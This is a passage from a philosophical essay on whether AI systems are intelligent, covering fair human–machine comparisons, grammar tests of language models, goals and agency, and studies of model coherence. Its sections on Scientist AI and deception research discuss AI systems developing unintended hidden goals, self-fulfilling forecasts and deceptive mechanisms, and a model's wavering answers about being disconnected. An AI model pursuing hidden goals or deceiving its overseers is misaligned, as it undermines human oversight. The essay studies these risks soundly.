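Buckner applies the idea to the complaint that artificial neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples than as one. This narrows the gap for learning to recognise objects,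 but it is less clear that it does so for Go, where AlphaGo still had to play about 2,000 times as many games as Lee.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish two forms of bias against machines. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a successful performance because the machine didn't do the task as people do. Better experiments can often correct auxiliary oversight, but mechanistic chauvinism is harder to deal with because it raises the question of which mechanisms should count.

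### What a failure shows

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A student who copies the right answers performs well without competence.

When researchers study people, they routinely use the distinction between competence and performance to explain both successes without competence and failures despite it. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers mostly apply only the first explanation to language models. They are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but slow to suspect that it failed despite having it. Linguists have also used the distinction to argue against the models. According to Millière's *Language Models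 as Models of Language* (2024), many linguists assume that the models capture only patterns in how people use language, not the competence behind it.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for what he calls "species-fair" comparisons, an idea he takes from research on babies and animals. When babies drop their toys, they may simply have poor control of their hands rather than no understanding of gravity. In puppet shows staged by psychologists, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating object to fall.

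A fair test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing had removed the obvious obstacle, so when he still failed, it was more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability.

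Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, and illustrates each with an experiment on vision:

- **Give the machine human limits.** The tiny changes to photographs that fool image classifiers are usually invisible to people. Elsayed and colleagues required them to work on classifiers that saw through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures then fooled people too, who took a cat for a dog when they saw it briefly.
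- **Give people the machine's limits.** A classifier may label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it has to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "some grey bars". Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels. They agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each of them.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but if the patch gets slightly smaller they suddenly can't. Classifiers seemed to decline gradually instead. The patches, though, were ones that researchers had selected using people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using the machine, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

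These experiments don't show that machine vision is like ours in general. In the patch experiment, people and machines needed different patches, so they must rely on different features.

Firestone's example of a machine failure that survives these checks is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on this task, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a fundamental inability of networks in which signals only travel forwards. But a year after Firestone's article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks. The nine networks failed a reasonable test, but their failure is weak evidence that no network of that type could learn the task.

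### Forty practice trials against none

A dispute about grammar shows how much the conditions of a comparison can matter. Consider the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." A reader who has reached "cabinets" has to expect "holds" rather than "hold", because the man does the holding, even though "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested language models on sentences nested this way. The models did worse than chance in the hardest condition, and people in an earlier experiment had done better.

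Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the human participants had done 40 practice trials before the experiment and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples. He therefore tested the model Chinchilla with a few correct sentences before each question. These sentences used different vocabulary from the test.

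Chinchilla did worse than chance in two difficult conditions when it was given no examples. With two short examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10 percent in every condition. A model a tenth of the size also beat the human results when given the same examples.

The examples seem mainly to have shown Chinchilla that correct grammar was wanted, rather than teaching it the grammar. When Lampinen used eight examples without any nesting, the model still did much better than people in the hardest condition. Lampinen compares testing a language model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. The model learns from the internet, which is full of jokes and hurried comments, so a mistake can be a sensible prediction of what comes next.

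He also reanalysed the human data and found that people did not clearly do better than chance when they first met the hardest structures after training. Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw the key structure five times, so it is hard to tell whether they improved with practice.

The original evidence that language models like Chinchilla can't handle sentences with nested grammar no longer holds. But it would be rash to conclude that Chinchilla is better than people at them, because the people tested read Italian and had to spot errors, while the model read English and had to choose a verb.

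### Asking a model, or measuring what it expects

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. A researcher can check directly whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can show it the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Asking the question also tests the model's ability to report on a sentence.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it questions, using six models. One dataset had 735 sentence pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Across the experiments, measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities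 of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) argues that the extra demands of answering a question can hide what small models know. People show a similar gap, since most native speakers use grammatical rules they couldn't explain.

Researchers have argued publicly over how to test language models' grasp of grammar. Vittoria Dentella and two colleagues asked language models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, and two of the models were right only 59 and 56 percent of the time. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a second version of each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. By this method, the same two models scored at or near 100 percent on every construction except one, a kind of nested sentence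 on which people had scored 47.1 percent.

Dentella's team replied that this comparison was also unfair, because people had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. In their *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella looked for a single probability cut-off above which sentences would count as grammatical. On this test, which was closer to the human task, the models' estimated accuracy fell back to 60 and 58 percent, even with the best cut-off.

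But a cut-off is a strange way to judge grammar, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its length. Suppose a correct sentence has twelve words with a typical probability of 1/10 each, and an incorrect one has five words with a typical probability of 1/100 each. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{12} = 10^{-12} \qquad P(\text{incorrect}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{5} = 10^{-10}$$

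and the incorrect sentence is 100 times as probable. A model could know the rules perfectly and still fail this test. Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one, and researchers could easily have given people the pairs as well.

Hu and colleagues also gave newer models the same question that people had answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, while the two older models stayed near chance. Leivada and colleagues object to the marking here too. The models were supposed to answer "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect, but the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" got full marks.

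More recent models still have some of this trouble. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) found that models asked to judge a sentence typically begin by paraphrasing or translating it, and often lose the feature they were supposed to check. Human proofreaders make a similar mistake when they read what the writer meant instead of what the writer wrote.

### Time to think, and the danger of excuses

The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People who stumble over a long sentence can recover if they have more time. Katzir argued in 2023 that a model always computes its probabilities in full, so extra time would not help it and its failures must be failures of competence.

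This was reasonable to say about a model that answers immediately, but developers have since built models that work through a problem first. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which a model did better on hard maths and science questions when Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues let it write more reasoning. Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step many times without writing anything down. One question asked what was too big when someone who puts glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more, although its network and the question had not changed. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra similarly scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

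A defender could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, and critics of Chomsky have complained that claims about competence can't be refuted. Von Osten might have said that Hans could add but blinkers upset him. Pfungst could rule that out because Hans also failed without blinkers when the questioner didn't know the answer. An excuse is worth taking seriously if it predicts that removing a particular obstacle will restore the performance, the obstacle is separate from the ability being tested, and removing it doesn't give away the answer.

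It can be hard to decide whether an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average people at letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Models have seen the ordinary alphabet very often, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave them puzzles with the letters in a new order. The models' performance fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The new puzzles were a better test of that ability than the originals, and they lowered the estimate of it.

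Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program. If so, the models may have understood the analogy but miscounted. People also have to keep track of their position, but they can look back at the alphabet. Asking for the rule and the letter separately could show whether a model failed to find the rule or found it and then miscounted.

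### Which mechanisms count?

These experiments concern failures, but a success can also be misleading. Block's giant look-up table would count as intelligent if mechanism never mattered. But a definition that considers mechanism has to specify which mechanisms qualify, and simply listing the ones people have would build in anthropocentric bias.

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a mechanism should be general and flexible to count as competence. A program with a general method for addition is competent even if no person adds that way, but a program that has memorised a large table of sums isn't, because it can't do a sum missing from the table.

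They describe small neural networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. A typical clock has 113 hours, which gives $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums, and the network sees about 30 percent of them in training. At first it memorises those and gets most of the others wrong. Later it develops a general method and gets the others right. The method treats numbers as angles and combines them using sines and cosines. Children don't learn to add this way, but it would be perverse to say that the network can't add on a clock.

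Generality needs a more careful definition, however. A table of all 12,769 sums would also be right every time, and Block's table has a sensible reply for every conversation within its time limit, so no question they can receive would reveal that they only look up answers. A table differs from a method in how it produces answers. If the clock has twice as many hours, a table needs four times as many entries, but a method needs little or no change. Deleting one entry from a table spoils one sum, whereas damaging a step in a method spoils every sum that uses it. Researchers can check for differences like these without comparing the system to people.

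The difference between relying on memorised answers and using a general method is one of degree. Most people learned their times tables by heart, so they recall 7 × 8 and use the result to work out a longer multiplication. The networks also combine memorised answers with a general method for a while, and Millière and Rathkopf report that leftover memorised answers can interfere with the general method. So finding some memorised answers in a language model doesn't show that it lacks competence.

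Another proposal makes the right mechanism depend on the purpose of the comparison. Buckner lists several purposes, including understanding human psychology, replacing human labour and deciding how to treat a system ethically. A psychologist modelling human memory needs a system that forgets what people forget, but a bank does not. Buckner is suspicious of critics who say that a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can change what these adjectives require whenever they like. He mentions critics who count learning as real only if the learner can demonstrate it using formal definitions, a standard that would exclude children learning to walk.

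Purposes can settle many practical disputes, but someone who just wants to know whether a machine is intelligent still needs an answer. The strongest reason to care about mechanism is that it affects what a system will do in untested cases. Maudlin's point about the origins of language models matters for the same reason. On this view, a strange mechanism isn't a defect in itself, but researchers who don't understand it will find it harder to predict where the system will fail.

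Millière and Rathkopf also warn against putting physical details into the definition of an ability. If remembering *means* having certain changes in brain cells, no computer can remember, and no experiment could show otherwise. They suggest using human abilities as a template for the initial search. Researchers would start by looking for something like human memory, find out what the machine does, and revise their categories. They might end up with abilities that have no human name, as one would expect if AI is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

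### Is intelligence in the eye of the observer?

Some people think the human perspective can't be removed from judgements of intelligence. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing said that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have little temptation to call it intelligent. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

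Turing suggested an experiment in which one person works through the written rules of a simple chess program by hand. A rather poor player in another room plays against either those rules or another poor player, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had tried a version of this.

In *What is intelligent life?*, an essay in *Aeon* magazine, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. They say we apply the label when someone solves a problem in a way that exceeds our expectations, and withdraw it when we stop being surprised. Some California ground squirrels look clever when they chew old rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but stupid when they freeze in front of cars. Both behaviours are inherited habits that usually protect them from predators.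 Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but only appears to someone standing in the right place.

This is a plausible account of how people judge intelligence, and it would help explain why they lose respect for each task a machine masters. But people can judge something intelligent without being surprised by it. They expect a good physicist to solve equations, and they don't think less of the physicist for doing so. Even if neuroscientists could one day explain and predict everything a person did, that person would still play chess just as well.

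Learning a machine's rules can also be a good reason to change your mind about it, because the rules can be new evidence of what it can do. Someone who discovers that ELIZA mostly turns a user's sentences into questions has learned that it would be useless in many other conversations.

The essay's own example of *Portia* spiders makes it hard to treat abilities as relative to expectations. These spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. Desmond and Haslam write that discovering this didn't change what the spiders had been doing all along. So the spiders had the ability even when everybody thought they were too simple for it. Researchers who measure how often the spiders reach their prey should get the same figure whatever they expect. The same is true of Chinchilla's error rate. Even the rainbow supports this, because anyone who knows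 where the sun and the observer are can calculate where it will appear.

Desmond and Haslam can accept all this and say that only the label is relative. People choose which abilities count as intelligence, much as zoologists chose which animals *piscis* would cover, but whether a spider or a program has those abilities doesn't depend on whether it surprises anyone.

Expectations still affect which experiments people think of doing, and so which abilities they discover. For many years nobody would have thought to test whether spiders can plan. Desmond and Haslam recommend asking what success might look like to a pigeon or a horseshoe crab, which could reveal abilities that a list of human ones would miss. Asking this also means assuming that the animal or machine is trying to succeed at something, which is easier to believe of a pigeon than of a program that predicts text.

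## Goals: can a system be intelligent without pursuing anything?

Asking what success looks like to a pigeon assumes that the pigeon is trying to do something, which few people doubt. It is less obvious what would make this true of a machine, or whether a machine has to try to do anything to be intelligent.

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system itself tracks and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. There are two well-known tests for whether a system has a goal. The first is whether it corrects itself, and the second is whether describing it as having goals helps people predict what it will do.

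### Feedback and the intentional stance

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft gunners. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it had to predict from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed studying any object by its output (the changes it makes in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). They called behaviour purposeful if it heads for some final condition, and "teleological" if feedback also controls it, so that signals about the remaining distance from the goal correct what the object does next. A torpedo that steers towards its target is teleological. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because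 the snake gets no feedback from the frog once the strike has begun.

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach, the intentional stance. As *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) explains it, we can describe a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps explain or predict its behaviour. We don't have to settle first whether the system really has a mind.

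A thermostat passes the feedback test. It compares the temperature with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and compares again, so it compensates if someone opens a window. The intentional stance adds very little, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts as much as "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees", and may predict more. A warm room is the owner's goal, but the thermostat tracks only the temperature of its sensor, so if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating will stay off even if the room freezes.

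A Venus flytrap snaps shut when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. Nothing guides the leaves once they start to close, so the catch resembles the snake's strike. There is some feedback afterwards, because the plant digests what it has caught only if the hairs keep moving, and otherwise reopens. Someone who says the plant wants insects will correctly predict that it closes on a fly, but may wrongly expect it to ignore the tip of a pencil.

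A chess engine passes both tests. It recalculates after every move its opponent makes, so it can reach checkmate by many routes. Someone who has never seen its code can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. But the goal doesn't extend beyond the board. An ordinary engine does nothing to stop someone from switching it off when it is winning.

Ward gives two conditions for agency and considers them essentially equivalent. The first is that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. The second is that the system has coherent goals and reliably adapts its behavior to reach them across many different settings. The chess engine suggests that the conditions are not equivalent, since it meets only the first. Usefulness also depends on who is predicting the system's behavior. An engineer who could follow every line of the engine's code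 would find it less useful to describe the engine in terms of beliefs and goals, but the engine would still correct its play in the same way.

A thermostat has a goal but is not intelligent, at least as most people use the word. Whether a system can be intelligent without a goal is a harder question.

### Is every standard a goal?

There is a short argument that it can't:

1. Being intelligent means doing well at something.
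2. Doing well requires a standard that separates better from worse.
3. A standard is a goal.
4. So an intelligent system has a goal.

Step 3 is the weak point, because the standard may belong to whoever judges the system rather than to the system itself. A thermometer can be accurate without trying to be, since its mercury just expands and we are the ones who want the right temperature. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as achieving goals, but in their measure of universal intelligence the rewards come from the environment, and even an agent that acts at random gets a score.

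A defender of step 3 can point out that if a system keeps meeting a standard in new situations, something probably steered it towards that standard. But the steering may have happened earlier, while the system was being made. A locksmith who files a key, tries it in the lock and files it again is pursuing a goal, but the finished key isn't. Training a language model is similar in that the training procedure repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts text and adjusts the network to do better. It doesn't follow that the finished network tracks its own accuracy.

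The comparison has limits, since a key only has to fit one lock. Someone crossing an unfamiliar city will meet closed roads and miss trains, and will fail without some way of noticing that the plan has gone wrong. Writing a long proof or a large piece of software is similar. This is a good reason to expect goals in any system that solves long problems, but that practical need doesn't make having a goal part of what "intelligent" means.

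### Motivation and reward

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Motivation comes first because they consider accomplishing goals central to intelligence. A system that acts towards a goal needs information about the current state and the desired one, and has to rank what it perceives as better or worse. They argue that a purely predictive model has no such ranking, because it represents which symbols tend to follow which, but none of them is good or bad for it.

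They require less than the word "motivation" suggests. They regard emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as properties of humans, not of intelligence, and say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. They imagine a language model on a server whose human partner tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, works out which earn the most, and sells more of those. The human chooses the goal, but the system has to come up with all the ideas for reaching it.

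The way they define intelligence weakens their conclusion. They describe the four properties as a superset of the traits that demonstrate intelligence, chosen so that anything with all of them is intelligent. That would show that the four together are enough, but not that each one is necessary, so a system might lack one and still be intelligent.

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). In one of their examples, a squirrel that needs enough food has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and perhaps bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. One simple goal in a complicated world could therefore produce many abilities without anyone designing each one.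 Ma and Narayanan broadly agree, but add that the reward must be grounded in real-world utility.

If this is right, maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, but it may not be necessary. Ward points out that a system trained with rewards may not adopt the reward as its own goal. A dog that learns to sit for biscuits may still sit when there are no biscuits, and its trainer may not know what it is after. The reward is the trainer's standard, and we need further evidence to show that it has become the dog's goal.

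### An oracle that waits for questions

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, answered the objection that language models lack agency in a reply quoted by Daily Nous. They concede that current models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked.

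It would be odd to deny that an oracle was intelligent if it could work out the answer to any question. But an oracle that acts only when asked may still pursue a goal while it works out the answer. A taxi driver, for example, waits for a passenger to name the destination, then gets there by whatever roads are open. Chen and colleagues show that a system can be intelligent without choosing when to begin, but not that it can be intelligent without tracking any outcome while it works.

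Calderonio gives more weight to the need for a start. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots change the design and make a substitute from other parts. In his view, the machines haven't decided to adapt, because they only execute a program that someone else started, whereas an animal can receive a signal and not respond. That difference may matter for deciding who is responsible if the car crashes, but the substitute part matters more than the button for the question of goals. When the factory couldn't build a working car in the usual way, it found another way, which is what the feedback test is meant to detect.

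A system can pursue a goal that came from someone else, just as an employee may work very hard towards a sales target that the manager invented. So although one could still say that the car was the owner's goal and not the factory's, this doesn't settle whether the factory pursued it. The same distinction applies to language models. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that if a prompt tells a model to play a ruthless stock trader, the trader's objective does not thereby become the model's own. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a model's role reveals its own goals, but it leaves open whether the model pursues the trader's objective while playing the part.

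The philosopher Will Conner thinks the oracle comparison is much too hasty. In the comments at Daily Nous, he suggests it is plausible that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Andrea Roli and colleagues had gone further in 2022, writing in a passage Calderonio quotes that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention.

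Conner's idea is most convincing for the smaller goals that serve a larger one. A doctor whose task is to find out why a patient is ill has to decide to order a blood test, then perhaps to ask about a recent holiday. If the case is new, nobody can supply all of these steps in advance, so a system that couldn't form such goals itself would not be very general. It is harder to see why the doctor also has to choose the overall task. A doctor who treats whoever comes through the door doesn't seem less intelligent than one who chooses which patients to treat.

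### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues worry that AI agents may come to pursue goals that nobody intended. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), they propose Scientist AI, a system closer to a pure oracle. It would have understanding without agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their results. If asked whether a drug will work, for example, the system would give a probability.

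Scientists also have to choose experiments, which looks like a job for an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilities can supply the design. One standard way to do this is to calculate how much each possible experiment $e$ should reduce uncertainty about which theory $T$ is true:

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\,H(T \mid o, e)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $o$ runs over the possible results. Suppose an infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A test that comes out positive for 90 percent of bacterial cases and 10 percent of viral ones would leave 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53. Taking the patient's height gains nothing. A machine can report these numbers without wanting to know what is wrong with the patient.

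The plan includes several precautions against hidden goals. For example, a forecast of an election can affect the election, so a system could learn to make forecasts that cause themselves to come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want the training objective to be independent of what happens in the real world.

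The strongest objection is that the formula only ranks experiments already on a list. For hard questions, someone has to think of the experiments and the theories first. There are too many possibilities to consider them all, so a system with limited computing power has to choose which ones to investigate. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that solving a new problem means breaking it into problems one can already solve, which requires keeping a long chain of reasoning on course.

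That seems right, and it probably means a very capable Scientist AI would have goals in the thin sense of the feedback test, because it would detect that a line of reasoning was failing and try another. But its search for a good explanation can stay within its reasoning, much as the chess engine's search stays on the board. Bengio and colleagues mainly want to exclude goals about the outside world. It is an open question whether they can do this in a very capable system, and their paper is a research plan that doesn't yet provide a working example.

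### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) argues the reverse in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, that a system can be an agent without being intelligent. He thinks true AI is possible but utterly implausible, and holds that systems like ChatGPT don't think, reason or understand but are a new kind of agent. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," he writes. A sea wave changes the beach but can't learn to change it in a better way. ChatGPT can act successfully and improve, though he says it does so without understanding anything.

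Floridi says language models have agency but not intelligence, while Chen and colleagues say nearly the opposite. They mostly mean different things by "agency" and "intelligence".

| Source | Intelligence | Agency or autonomy | How they are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi | Understanding and reflecting | Acting successfully and learning to do better | Agency can exist without intelligence |
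| Chen and colleagues | Ability at almost all human cognitive tasks | Forming goals and starting actions unprompted | Intelligence can exist without autonomy |
| Bengio and colleagues | Understanding the world well enough to explain and predict it | Changing the world to achieve goals | Intelligence can exist without agency |
| Ma and Narayanan | Motivation, prediction, grasp of causes and learning | Continuously sensing and acting in an environment | Intelligence requires goals, but someone else can set them |

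Floridi could agree with Chen and colleagues that a chatbot waits for a question, usually gives a good answer, and got better through training on feedback, but they would still disagree about whether it understands anything. McCarthy defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, anything that used computation to achieve its goals would have some intelligence, so Floridi's description would be close to a contradiction.

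Floridi cites ChatGPT's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter" as evidence that it lacked understanding. He also notes that such errors tend to disappear as developers correct them. If the error is evidence against understanding, then success on new puzzles of the same kind should be evidence for it, though not decisive evidence. Floridi could reply that the system still processes only the form of the text, not its meaning, but then his view would rest mainly on that claim rather than on the mistakes.

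### Are cleverer systems more single-minded?

If goals come with intelligence, we might expect more capable systems to pursue them more consistently. Asking a model what it wants is not enough to test this. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model has to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software always picks the model's most probable next word until the model is asked for the number, and then picks partly at random. Every game is identical until that question, but the answer may be 7 in one game and 3 in another. The model can't have settled on either number beforehand, even if it says it did. A model's account of its goals could also be made up only when someone asks for it.

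Mazeika and his colleagues relied on large numbers of choices instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and pooled the answers. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and modelled the chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ as

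$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time. If no set of utilities fits the answers, the preferences are incoherent.

The fit improved with model size. A clear sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Three preferences settled by coin tosses would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are cycles. The largest models formed cycles less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. They conclude that language models have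 value systems in a meaningful sense.

The answers are far from random, but a consistent ranking is not in itself a goal. An atlas ranks mountains consistently by height and has no goals. A model that has learned from human writing what people usually prefer could also give consistent answers without doing anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The question about paintings is closer to a decision, but the situation is hypothetical and the model only has to give an answer.

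Pooling the answers from both orderings can also make a contradiction look like indifference. A model that always picks option A, whatever it is, will choose each outcome half the time once the order is swapped.

An earlier survey suggested that intelligence makes behaviour *less* coherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities that one group judged more intelligent were ones the other group judged less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

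He presents the survey as a pilot and gives good reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. We may also understand a crow's plans less well than a sea anemone's, and mistake behavior we don't understand for incoherence. A less coherent entity can still be more effective. If one system applies 80 percent of its 100 units of ability to its goal and another applies 30 percent of its 1,000, the first applies 80 units and the second applies 300.

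Another problem was the survey's wording, which asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that these can differ. A thermostat is more single-minded than Google, but a company with many aims may pursue all of them quite efficiently. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution is undermining themselves, which is the more damaging kind of incoherence.

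Sohl-Dickstein later tried to measure coherence directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, of whom he is one, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too heavy has bias, while one that reads too heavy on some days and too light on others has variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They reasoned that an AI steadily pursuing the wrong goal would make mostly biased errors, whereas a hot mess would make varying errors.

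The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but much more of their error came from variance. In one extreme case, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

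Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second result was very noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their aim improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

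The LessWrong post objects that "incoherence" is a misleading name for this measure, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a strong one has 0.01 and 0.04. Variance makes up 25 percent of the weak model's error and 80 percent of the strong model's, so the strong model counts as more incoherent even though its answers vary less and it is wrong far less often.

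One of the researchers accepted part of this in the comments and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another reply defended the claim about intelligence because two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the small networks, and the results from the third, which used real language models, were mixed. The finding about longer reasoning is much better supported.

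Mazeika and colleagues seem to disagree with Hägele and colleagues about whether capable models are coherent, but both results could easily be true of the same model. Mazeika and colleagues pool many answers before looking for consistency, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. If Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected are split evenly for and against, pooling them makes the model look indifferent.

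Opening a window tests whether a thermostat will make up for the lost heat. Neither study includes a comparable test of a language model. The software repairs come closest, because the model has to act, see what happens and try again, but Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests the finished code passed in each of 30 runs. To find out whether the model was pursuing a working program, someone would have to block its usual approach partway through and see whether it found another.

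## Purpose: does intelligence exist for something?

A model that found another way to a working program would have shown that it had a goal. Whether its intelligence is *for* anything is a separate question, partly because people use "purpose" in at least four senses. A guide dog illustrates all of them:

- **Goal.** What the dog itself is pursuing, such as the far kerb or a biscuit.
- **Assigned purpose.** What a maker or user wants the dog for. The charity that trained it wants it to lead a blind person safely.
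- **Selected function.** What a trait did for the dog's ancestors that explains why the dog has it now. The dog's nose is for smelling, because wolves that smelled well left more offspring.
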